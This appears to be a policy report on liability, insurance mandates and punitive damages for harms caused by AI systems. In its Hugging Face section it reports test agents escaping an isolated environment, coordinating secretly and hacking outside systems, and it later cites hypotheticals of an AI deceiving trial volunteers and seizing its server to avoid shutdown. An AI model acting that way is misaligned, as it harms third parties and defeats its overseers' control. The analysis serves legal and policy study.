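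Causation is easier to prove when a system does something it should never do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. The AI LEAD Act would similarly let victims establish a defect without identifying the precise one, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Such inferences are less reliable for a loan refusal or a medical error, which could be the system's fault or a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

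### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own and had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

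Hugging Face had no dealings with OpenAI over the models in the test, so it was a third party. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and gave them their task, which made it the developer, deployer and user. There was no need to divide responsibility by contract, and no outside criminal had misused the models. OpenAI's own report largely settled the question of causation.

Under strict liability, a court would mainly have to decide the size of the loss. Under negligence, it would also have to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to isolate the test. The agents exploited many weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face had been careless. An ordinary company might fairly answer that nobody expected it to withstand 700 cooperating agents.

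Axios reported in August 2026 that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. This suggests that they may investigate it under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. According to Humanoid Liability, California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

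Some invented numbers show why it matters whether a state can sue. Suppose such a break-in costs the platform $5 million and its many users $25 million in small losses. A better testing environment would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%, preventing $4.5 million in expected harm. If only the platform sues, the developer expects to lose $1 million without the better environment, so it does not buy one under either liability rule. If a state can also recover the users' $25 million, the expected loss rises to $6 million and the developer buys the better environment.

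Later disclosures have made the next break-in easier to foresee. OpenAI has admitted that its agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and got into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. A developer that tests such agents in 2027 will struggle to persuade a court that it had no warning.

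### Two bills after the break-in

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something the law would punish in a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is too broad for civil claims, since Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. But the warning matters for the White House, which prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to rely on.

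Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and developers if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

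The bill would apply a form of negligence to developers, which is easier to prove than intent. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, a developer testing powerful agents would struggle to deny knowing that they could hack, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help an injured pedestrian or a person whom an agent defrauded without unlawfully entering a computer system.

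Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, Hugging Face would not need to prove anything about how OpenAI had isolated its test.

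As of mid-October, Congress had passed neither proposal, and Trahan had not yet turned her discussion draft into a formal bill. The two could work together, with the CLAIM Act compensating victims and the Hawley-Murphy bill punishing recklessness. But without a limit on liability where the alternative to AI causes more harm, the CLAIM Act's rule could have the same effect as strict liability for robots but not vans. Even if an agent made fewer mistakes than a human clerk, its developer would pay more in damages than the clerk's careful employer, who is liable only for negligence.

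### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that this breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran sees the proposal and the EU's new Product Liability Directive as recognition that victims of AI harms are at a disadvantage in court.

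The Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap for third parties, because people can claim under it for injuries and damaged property but companies cannot. A European firm whose records an AI agent destroyed would have to use national law, and in most cases would have to prove both fault and causation. Suppose the firm has lost €500,000, a lawsuit would cost €200,000 and it has a 30% chance of proving its case. It can expect to recover €150,000, so it does not sue. If the directive's presumption applied and raised its chance to 60%, it could expect €300,000 and the claim would be worth bringing.

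## Requiring insurance: when a mandate increases care and when it reduces it

A victim who wins in court still gets little from a defendant with few assets. An insurance mandate makes an insurer's money available to pay the claim. It can also make the defendant more careful, but only if the insurer charges careful firms less. If the insurer charges every firm the same, a mandate can make accidents more likely.

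### What care saves an insured firm

Suppose an AI developer with $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Spending $30 million a year on care would cut the chance to 0.2% and prevent $80 million of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so care lowers its own expected loss only from $10 million to $2 million. Spending $30 million would save it only $8 million, so it skips the care.

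The table shows how insurance changes the saving if premiums equal the claims that the insurer expects to pay.

| Cover | How the insurer sets the premium | What care saves the firm each year | Does the firm take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No premium | $8 million | No |
| $500 million | By the care it observes | $12 million | No |
| $2 billion | By the care it observes | $24 million | No |
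| $10 billion | By the care it observes | $80 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | The same for every firm | Nothing | No |

With $500 million of cover, care lowers the premium by $4 million and protects the firm's own $1 billion, which is worth another $8 million. That $12 million total is less than the $30 million that care costs. Care saves 0.8% of what the firm and its insurer could pay together, so they need $3.75 billion between them before it pays for itself. The law would therefore have to require at least $2.75 billion of cover. The insurer's pricing doesn't have to be exact. With full cover, an insurer that noticed only half the reduction in risk would still cut the premium by $40 million, enough for the firm to choose care.

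Flat premiums do the most damage where care is cheap. If the same reduction in risk cost only $5 million, the uninsured developer would pay for it to save $8 million in expected losses. With full cover at a flat premium, the developer would save nothing by paying for it, so it would not, and the mandate would make the disaster five times as likely. A flat-priced policy of $500 million would not weaken care against the $10 billion disaster, which would still cost the developer everything it owns. But it would weaken care against a $400 million accident, because the insurer would pay for all of it.

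Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), explains why firms that could owe more than they own rarely buy full cover by choice. Someone with $20,000 who has a 10% chance of owing $100,000 would pay $10,000 for full cover, $8,000 of it for damages they could not have paid anyway. He shows that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to none if they can't. In the second case, it might be better to forbid liability insurance so that injurers risk their own assets, though this would leave them unprotected against bad luck.

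Insurers can usually measure how much a firm does more easily than how carefully it does it. Shavell's examples are the miles a person drives and the gallons of oil a company ships, and an AI insurer could count users or agents. Suppose a developer's business is worth $60 million a year before the costs of care and accidents, and causes $100 million of expected harm. Without a mandate, it would stay open. A $100 million premium that ignored care would close it, leaving society $40 million better off even though nobody took more care. A premium that reflected care would be better still, because the developer would spend $50 million on care and insurance, stay open and have $10 million left over.

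A mandate increases what a firm can pay, but it doesn't make victims more likely to sue. If only one victim in ten finds out whose AI agent damaged their records, the insurer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm and sets the premium accordingly. The firm then has no more reason to take care than it would without the mandate.

Insurance works better for the small deployer with $100,000 whose agent might do $1 million of damage. With so little to lose, that deployer wouldn't pay the developer $1,000 for a safer version. If the law required $1 million of cover and the insurer charged less for the safer version, the deployer would save $8,000 in premiums, so it would pay the $1,000. The insurer would only need to know which version the deployer uses. A legislature could therefore require insurance instead of making the developer jointly liable.

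### Requiring assets instead

A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. With $3.75 billion to lose, the developer would take the $30 million precaution without an insurer monitoring it. But the precaution's net benefit to society is $50 million a year, so holding another $2.75 billion in reserve is worthwhile only if that costs less than about 1.8% a year. An asset requirement also shuts out small firms that an insurer might have judged safe.

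The choice between requiring insurance and requiring firms to hold assets depends mainly on whether insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. If they can't, an asset requirement is better for safety because each firm still has its own money at stake. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, economic models also suggest that asset requirements may be better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

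Many large companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. For these companies, a mandate that accepts captives is little more than an asset requirement, because nobody outside the company checks its safety or puts money at risk.

### Evidence from oil wells, fuel tanks and cars

The best evidence that a mandate can work comes from Texas, which began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds in the early 2000s. Most producers needed a bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they ran. An insurer that issues a bond promises to pay for damage the producer leaves behind, and can then demand the money back. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses records of every producer in the state. Producers had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, so Boomhower could compare similar firms that came under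 the rule in different months.

An earlier draft of his study reported that the rule immediately drove about 6% of producers out of business, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. Pollution and other environmental problems fell sharply. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from closing firms that were profitable only because they could leave others to pay for their damage.

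*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found signs of companies avoiding liability in a wider range of industries. It compared industries by how much their workers were exposed to substances that cause cancer, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This suggests that large companies left dangerous work to small ones that could go bankrupt if victims sued. Industries differ in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than Boomhower's. An AI company could similarly move risky tests into a subsidiary with little money. An insurance mandate that applied to whoever ran the tests would make this less attractive.

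Insurance also seems to encourage more care when its price reflects risk. Michigan closed a public fund that charged owners of underground fuel tanks the same however safe their tanks were, and owners then had to buy private insurance priced by their own risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years.

Compulsory car insurance has a worse record. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory, and concluded that having more insured drivers led to more traffic deaths. In those years, insurers rarely saw how people drove. Some now offer discounts to drivers who let them record their driving, and an American study cited by Trout found that drivers who accepted became 30% safer.

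### What insurers can correct, and when they succeed

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most detailed case for requiring AI developers to carry insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but states that the company did not fund the research. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when it reduces harm despite moral hazard, and asks which mistakes insurers could correct and whether they would.

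A shortage of assets is only one cause of too little care. Companies racing for customers may neglect safety research, especially if rivals could copy the results for free. A company may also overlook the harm its accident could do to the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident harmed the reputation of nuclear power. Firms may count on a government rescue, and founders may be overconfident. An insurer of the whole industry doesn't compete with these companies, and would pay less in claims if safety research succeeded. Trout thinks insurers have less to correct when accidents harm customers, because customers already give firms a reason to prevent those accidents.

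Trout expects insurers to work hardest to prevent harm when they cover a few large policies, because inspecting a customer costs about the same whether its policy is worth $1 million or $1 billion. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. He also favours specialised insurers and customer-owned mutuals, because a mutual returns what it saves on claims to the firms that prevented the accidents. Insurers struggle when harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, because the careless firm may no longer exist by the time they could raise its premium.

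Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), doubt that most insurers do much to reduce harm. One reason is competition. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million finding out which safeguards stop AI agents from deleting records, and its customers' claims fall by $20 million. A rival can copy the findings and win those customers with an equally low premium, without paying for the research. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that deductibles do not show that insurance encourages care, because a deductible is the part of a loss that the customer still pays and is therefore uninsured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal. He sees the competition problem as a reason to want a single specialised insurer, and notes that sceptics agree that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

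Insurance against hacking and data theft is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) concluded that it had mostly failed to make customers more secure. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarises their argument that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. Insurers also routinely reimbursed customers for ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers hire lawyers who help keep damaging findings about a breach confidential, which reduces what the customer owes without making anyone safer.

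An AI insurer could likewise advise a developer to keep its worst test results out of writing. Trout thinks strict liability makes this less tempting, because a firm can no longer avoid liability by hiding evidence of carelessness. He accepts that insurers would struggle to tell one developer's technical risk from another's, but thinks they could still refuse cover to firms without certain safeguards, as cyber insurers do with firms whose staff log in with only a password. They could also base premiums on a firm's size and sector, which would discourage risky activity even if it did little to make firms more careful.

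Shavell notes that an insurer that can't observe care beforehand can encourage it by refusing to pay if it finds after an accident that the customer broke the policy's safety conditions. But if the customer is bankrupt, the victims then get nothing, which is a drawback when the law exists partly to protect them. A mandate can require the insurer to pay them anyway and recover the money from the customer, but the threat of recovery has little effect on a firm that has already lost everything.

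### The market for AI insurance in 2026

A mandate also depends on insurers being willing to sell cover, and many have been withdrawing it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. By September it was on thousands of policies, Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2026. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

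Some AI exclusions are very broad. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could trigger the exclusion just by mentioning AI. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that sweeping exclusions could cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Other insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, although American courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Wolff notes in Tufts Now that after a cyberattack it may be hard to prove whether the attacker used AI.

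These exclusions give a company that can pay for its own accidents more reason to be careful. But a small deployer that loses cover may be unable to pay its victims and may have no insurer checking its safeguards.

Insurers find premiums hard to set because claims and losses involving AI range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also worry that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all the deployers use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still 100 claims a year, but on average 99 years in 100 would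 have no claims and one would have 10,000, costing $10 billion. Premiums based on the average would not cover the claims in that year.

Specialist insurers offer modest amounts. Armilla AI covers firms for up to $25 million against failures such as made-up answers and regulatory breaches, and AIUC covers them for up to $50 million. Munich Re's aiSure pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so insurer and customer have to measure performance. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative AI, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Those users may need cover more, because OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous year, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Both companies promise to protect customers against copyright claims.

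AI developers can buy more cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk in 2025. That is at most a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

Allen argues that insurers have begun to restrict the use of AI without offering cover to firms that use it responsibly. If a legislature requires more cover than insurers will sell, its mandate amounts to a ban on the activity. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market will grow as it did for cyber risks. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to become an ordinary business product, so even if they are right in the long run, a mandate could fail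 in 2027. Allen proposes a shared database of AI incidents, with confidentiality for companies that report them, so that insurers can estimate losses sooner.

### Whether developers could pay

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups probably could not pay, because they were losing money and their main assets were software and skilled staff who might leave. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money if their investors didn't panic. These figures are out of date, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which would make it easier to raise money but would not guarantee that investors would buy shares after a disaster.

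The table shows how much more the victims of four hypothetical firms could collect under a mandate.

| Firm | Assets | Possible harm | Required cover | Effect on what victims could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot company | $2 million | $200,000 | $1 million | None, as it could already pay in full |
| Small deployer of an AI agent | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million | Rises tenfold |
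| Mid-sized developer | $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | Triples |
| One of the richest developers | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $2 billion | Rises by 2% |

A mandate therefore does most for victims of small firms. It can still make the richest developers more careful if the insurer judges safety better than they do, but a premium on $2 billion of cover will hardly change how much such a company has to lose. Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets was not the leading developers' main problem. He doubts that their chief executives would act very differently if they had to set aside $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe that whoever wins the race to build advanced AI will shape humanity's future.

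### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers of the most capable models and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a highly rated outside insurer, and could not use a captive (an insurer it owns). The policy could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or the other disasters that insurers usually leave out. If a mandate instead required many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million each, and allowed exclusions and captives, he expects that insurers would compete on price, do little to investigate the risks and wait to see what claims arrive.

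Insurers would probably not sell the larger policies voluntarily. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might cover several hundred million dollars of such risk for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the cover, and that hardly any would go far beyond $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost the mid-sized developer in the first example $30 million to $50 million a year, although its insurer would expect to pay only $5 million in claims. Most of that price reflects the insurer's uncertainty. The price would encourage care only if the insurer lowered it for safer developers.

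Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, as American nuclear operators eventually did, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers refused. He repeats the idea with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, founders of AIUC, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), published by Lawfare. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, so experts never establish what went wrong. Their mutual would set safety standards, have developers review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research.

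Suppose five developers owned a mutual insurer and shared every claim equally. A $2 billion claim against one would cost each of the others $400 million, so they would all have a reason to inspect its work, and they would understand that work better than an ordinary insurer could. But the mutual's money would come from the developers, so it would add little to what they could pay together. A new competitor would also depend on its rivals for the insurance it needed to operate. And under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer low industry standards, because courts often judge care by what the industry usually does. Trout recognises this danger and recommends strict liability partly for that reason.

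The Texas evidence counts against Trout's dismissal of broad, shallow mandates. Texas required small bonds from every producer, and the main benefit was that the worst small firms closed. But Texas had decades of experience with oil wells, and inspectors could see whether a producer had sealed one. A broad AI mandate is most likely to repeat that success where a precaution is as easy to check as a sealed well, such as having a person approve an agent's deletions. Trout's case for a narrow mandate is strongest where only experts can judge the precautions, and the two kinds of mandate could coexist.

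### Mandates in force and proposed

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire followed. Similar rules already cover some AI systems. A company that tests driverless cars on California's roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Because the company may use its own funds, the rule protects victims but does not ensure that an insurer checks the cars.

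No general mandate for AI has followed. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and damages capped at €2 million for injuries or deaths and €1 million for damaged property. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend mandates for certain uses of AI in the United States, alongside strict liability for some harms. Several of them worked for a Japanese insurance group. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, similar to that required for nuclear power. Allen objects that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

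A law that requires insurance needs a way to keep the minimum cover up to date. California set the minimum for drivers at $15,000 per injured person in 1967 and didn't raise it until 2025, by which time inflation had removed most of its value. The harm AI agents can do might grow much faster than prices. A legislature could let a regulator reset the minimum each year, based on the largest recent losses and on what newer systems can do.

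## Catastrophic harm: what liability can still do

A developer with $100 billion could pay four-fifths of the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion. It could pay less than 1% of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, which was $16 trillion by one estimate. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses both damage figures to suggest how much harm an AI system might help cause.

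Insurance does not come close to filling the gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the largest possible loss among the classic conditions for insuring a risk. Gabriel Weil said on the AXRP podcast (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024) that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover roughly a thousand deaths.

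Human extinction would also leave nobody to bring a claim, and a lesser catastrophe might stop the courts from working. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, justifies strict liability for developers partly by arguing that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure such losses. However, most developers could not absorb them either.

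### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, whenever an accident could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for the disasters they risk when a smaller accident brings them to court.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million, but the victims of such a disaster could not collect full compensation. The model also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. If courts add $100 million to the compensation for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, for the risk of disaster. A safety step that costs $400,000 and halves that risk would then save the developer an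 expected $500,000, as long as juries would recognise the improvement and halve the award.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total harm the developer should have expected from accidents small enough to pay for. In the example, N is $1 million, CP is $10 million and CT is $100,000 (1% of $10 million), so the award is $100 million.

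EP measures how far the precautions that prevent this plaintiff's injury would also prevent the disaster. If a precaution that halves the chance of the injury also halves the chance of disaster, EP is 1. If it cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the smaller accidents. Suppose the model might deceive patients (EP of 1) or miscalculate bills (EP of 0.2), and each accident has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage. The deceived patients would receive about $83 million in punitive damages and the overcharged customers about $17 million. The developer still expects to pay $1 million in punitive damages in total, but it has more reason to work on deception.

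In Weil's best-known illustration, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so the hundred plaintiffs each receive $20 million in punitive damages.

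That $2 billion is enough only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the developer expect to pay the full $2 billion, the jury would have to award $20 billion, or $200 billion if the chance was 1%. Weil's formula allows for this because CT is expected harm. But he also suggests estimating CT by counting the harm the system has actually done, which would omit this correction.

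Weil's method can therefore charge in full only while N, divided by the chance of a smaller accident, is no more than the developer can pay. A developer with $100 billion and a 1% chance of a smaller accident could be charged in full for up to $1 billion of expected harm, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Under ordinary liability, it would expect to pay only $100 million for the same risk. Punitive damages would make its incentive to reduce that risk ten times as strong, though they still wouldn't cover greater risks in full.

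### Whether small accidents come first

A developer that doesn't expect a smaller accident won't expect to pay punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that his scheme doesn't need many such accidents, or even any, if developers believe one is likely before a catastrophe. Besides the drug trial, another of his hypothetical examples is a system that scams people online to gather resources and takes over its server before anyone shuts it down.

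The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI systems can misbehave seriously while the damage is still small enough to pay for, but other dangerous systems may not give such a warning. A model might behave well until it is able to do enormous harm, and a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen might cause a catastrophe on the first attempt. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

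Developers could also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the disaster. Suppose the developer in the first example trains its model to avoid the small accident, cutting its chance from 1% to 0.5%, but leaves the one-in-a-million chance of disaster unchanged. By Weil's formula, the award should double to $200 million, so the developer's expected punitive damages would stay the same. A jury that did not know about the change would still award $100 million, and the developer would save an expected $500,000 without reducing the danger of disaster. If it eliminated small accidents altogether, it would pay no punitive damages. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges the problem and says that juries should therefore give heavy weight to EP.

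### What juries could estimate and courts would allow

To estimate N, juries would have to decide how likely the disaster looked at release. Weil suggests that outside evaluators test whether a model can, for example, help build a weapon, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm across such scenarios would give a minimum figure. The evaluators may use the accident to choose which scenarios to examine, but the jury should judge the developer by what it knew or should have known beforehand.

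Experts could give very different estimates of the chance of a disaster. Suppose one puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in a million and another at one in a thousand. If a smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, the right award after it would be $100 million by the first estimate and $100 billion by the second. Weil replies that developers respond to the award they expect, so errors do little damage if juries are right on average. This holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, and half of juries award nothing and the other half $2 billion. A developer with $1 billion can pay only half of the larger award, so it expects to pay $500 million on average.

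The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that would raise the award for each warning sign on a checklist that the accident met. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary, and that juries would still have to judge how far each warning sign applied. He also points out that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to decide before they have seen the system fail. But regulators can sometimes use a much rougher estimate than a jury, which has to set a specific award. For example, a $5 million test that halves the risk is worth requiring whether the expected harm is $20 million or $20 billion.

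American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the drug trial would be 200 times. Weil expects courts to refuse such awards, and notes that they have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's better-known proposal to raise damages when injurers often escape lawsuits. He therefore hopes that legislatures will change the rules, which would also warn developers before the first case. A statute would not remove the constitutional limits, but the warning might satisfy some of the Court's concerns.

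Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that such awards would do little for safety even if courts allowed them, because few accidents may be reliably linked to catastrophic risks, courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that accident law should play a supporting role until proper regulation arrives. Weil wants accident law to be central, with regulation and subsidies filling the gaps, but he would combine it with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

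### Limited liability on the nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and proposes that developers of the most capable models carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could claim only from the developer, and the law would cap the total. Developers would have to insure the liability.

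Trout makes liability exclusive because one disaster could otherwise produce claims on many companies' policies, and insurers would set aside money for all of them. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that the cap has little downside because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so the law can set the cap well above what the developer could pay alone and require insurance for the difference. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful and thinks it would mainly reduce AI development.

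However, less development might be the right result. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is $100 million of expected harm, but a developer whose liability is capped at $200 billion would face only $20 million of it. The developer would go ahead with a model worth $60 million to society, even though the expected harm is greater than that.

The size of the cap is also a problem. By Trout's estimate, commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If liability were capped at that amount and developers had to buy full cover priced by risk, a developer worth $1 billion would have twenty times as much reason to take care as it has now. But a developer worth $100 billion would have only a fifth as much as now, because the cap would protect $80 billion of its own money. If the cap were $200 billion, no developer could buy the required cover. A cap therefore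 suits smaller developers, and for the richest ones it should be no lower than what they could pay themselves.

Nuclear power companies also police one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one operator ignored its warnings, the institute raised them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to two top executives being dismissed. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that faces no competition in selling nuclear liability cover, also inspects plants. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly if they have to pool their money. AI developers would probably cooperate less readily because they compete for the same customers, while power companies have mostly served separate areas.

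### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It caps the industry's liability to the public after an accident and ensures that money up to the cap is available. Plant owners carry all the liability, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences, which brings the rule close to strict liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the amounts available after one accident.

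| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All participating reactors equally, at up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same reactors, at up to about $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

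The total is about $16.3 billion, based on 95 reactors in the pool. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, but a unit at San Onofre in California also still takes part in the pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, so the industry would need more than six years to pay in full.

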